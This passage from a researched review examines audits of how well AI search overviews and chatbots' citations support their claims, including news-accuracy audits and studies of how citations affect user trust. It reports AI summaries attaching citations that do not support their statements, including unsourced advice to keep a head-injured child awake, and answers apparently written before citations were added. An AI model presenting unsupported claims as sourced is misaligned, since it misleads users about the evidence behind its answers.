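The audits also used different checkers. Xu and colleagues' model matched human judgments on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts and was too lenient on the other two. Agnoli and colleagues used an earlier version of Oumi's model, which matched human judgments on only 81 of 100 statements and was usually too strict when it differed. After correcting for these errors, they estimate that 56.7% of the cited statements had support, with a range of 45% to 69%.

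Their percentage also leaves out the overviews' 4,996 factual statements without a citation, about a fifth of all statements. Citation recall would count these as failures, which lowers the share from 47% to 33%, or from 57% to 40% with the correction. Neither figure includes the 2,618 statements that the researchers could not settle because no readable page supported them and at least one cited page was unavailable.

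The questions probably matter most. Half of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sport, where a page often states the fact outright. The health questions averaged 44 words, and most required an answer with many parts. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the cited pages.

### Unsupported claims and wrong answers

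Agnoli and colleagues tested whether poorly supported overviews were also less accurate by having GPT-4.1 grade overviews against criteria that physicians wrote for each question. An overview's score for accuracy and completeness was unrelated to the share of its statements that were supported (correlation 0.01). The 320 graded overviews with no sources scored about the same as the rest. One explanation they offer is post-rationalization, in which the model writes the answer first and then adds citations.

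Oumi's figures show a somewhat closer connection between citation support and correctness. About 68% of the claims in correct overviews had support, compared with roughly half in incorrect ones. The SimpleQA questions have a single short answer, so a page that supports the overview is usually enough to determine whether it is right. A medical answer can be accurate but incomplete, and its citations don't show what is missing.

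Two wrong answers in the New York Times article show that opening the cited sources exposes some errors but not others. Google linked to the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma among its inductees, but its overview said there was no record of Ma's induction. A reader who opened the link would have seen the mistake. In the other case, the overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, when the correct year is 1986. A reader could not have settled the date from the three sources it cited, because a Facebook post gave no opening date, a travel blog was inexact about it, and a Wikipedia article gave both years.

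The article also reports that correct answers became harder to check when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Between October 2025 and February 2026, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers with an unsupported claim reportedly rose from 37% to 56%. Webb's account shows that these last two figures are shares of all answers, right or wrong, to the 158 questions that Oumi could compare in both rounds. As shares of correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. The increase is probably too large to be chance, but it comes from a small selection of questions for which Oumi could recover every cited fragment.

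Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three points of their scores on a corrected version that Google made. That answers the objection about errors but not the one about what people search for, because both sets contain the same type of question. Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells tools for building checkers like the one it used.

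### Audits by broadcasters and journalists

The largest audit by public bodies covered chatbots rather than search summaries. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested how the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. The evaluation took place in June and July 2025, according to a companion BBC/EBU toolkit. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% contained major factual errors. Gemini did worst on sourcing, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*.

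The 31% figure is a share of answers and covers missing and misattributed sources as well as unsupported claims, so it can't be converted into recall or precision. The evaluators were professional journalists, who are qualified to judge news, but their employers have a stake in the results because they compete with the assistants for audiences. In July 2026 the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, was calling for AI companies to be held accountable for the accuracy of generated news. Advanced Television's report on that appeal, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still gave the 2025 results, by then a year out of date.

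Chatbots did better in a newer test by the US broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that they mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and outperformed search engines. The AI summaries above search results fared worse. The test used 30 questions, six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The test measured whether a system rejects a false premise, so a chatbot could do perfectly and still attach a link that doesn't support its correction.

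### Answers that change when someone asks again

Auditors usually ask each question once, but a system can cite different sources the next time. Sielinski, who works for a company in this field, sent the same sets of 200 shopping questions to Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Gemini, once a day for nine days and at ten-minute intervals. The cited websites changed considerably between rounds, although the pages stayed largely the same. In one round about running gear, Tom's Guide received 9.5% of SearchGPT's citations, with an uncertainty range of 5.5% to 12.5%.

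This variation matters less for an average over thousands of questions than for a single striking example, which other people may be unable to reproduce. It also affects ordinary checking, because two people who ask the same question may see different sources. If one of them finds that the cited sources support the answer, the other learns little about their own links.

### Citations, trust and preference

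People who rarely open sources may still take the presence of citations as a sign of quality. Ding and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning participants to see zero, one or five citations with every answer. The citations were either "valid", meaning the top Google results for the chatbot's answer, or taken at random from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

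Answers with citations received significantly higher ratings than answers without, and five citations did no better than one. Random citations earned less trust than valid ones. According to the paper's abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the direct comparison in the text is weaker. It covers only random citations that people had looked at, and those answers averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. The analysis of one, five or no citations also appears to treat some 3,000 ratings from 303 people as independent, so it probably overstates the certainty of the results.

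People who looked at a citation tended to give lower ratings. Looking may have lowered their trust, or they may have looked because they already had doubts. Participants chose whether to look, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes between March and May 2025 on a public website where people asked their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed systems and voted for the better one. Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win.

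For about 800 of the conversations, a language model also labelled whether each cited page supported the claim beside it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Miroyan and colleagues then used a Bradley–Terry model, which predicts the winner of each pair from the differences between the two answers. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit advantage in either kind of citation, on the study's scale, would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

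One would expect this pattern if most voters never opened the links, since a supporting citation and an irrelevant one look alike until opened. But the study didn't record clicks, and its results are correlations. A system that cites more pages may also have searched more thoroughly and written a better answer. Some of the "irrelevant" citations were also near misses, such as a page on the right topic that didn't quite state the claim, and a voter who opened one might not have objected.

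Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media did slightly better in the votes, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, perhaps because its articles are long and less useful for recent events. The reliability of a news outlet seems to have mattered less than the type of source. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) examined 1,534 votes from the same website in which both answers cited news, and found no significant link between people's choices and the outlets' quality or political leaning.
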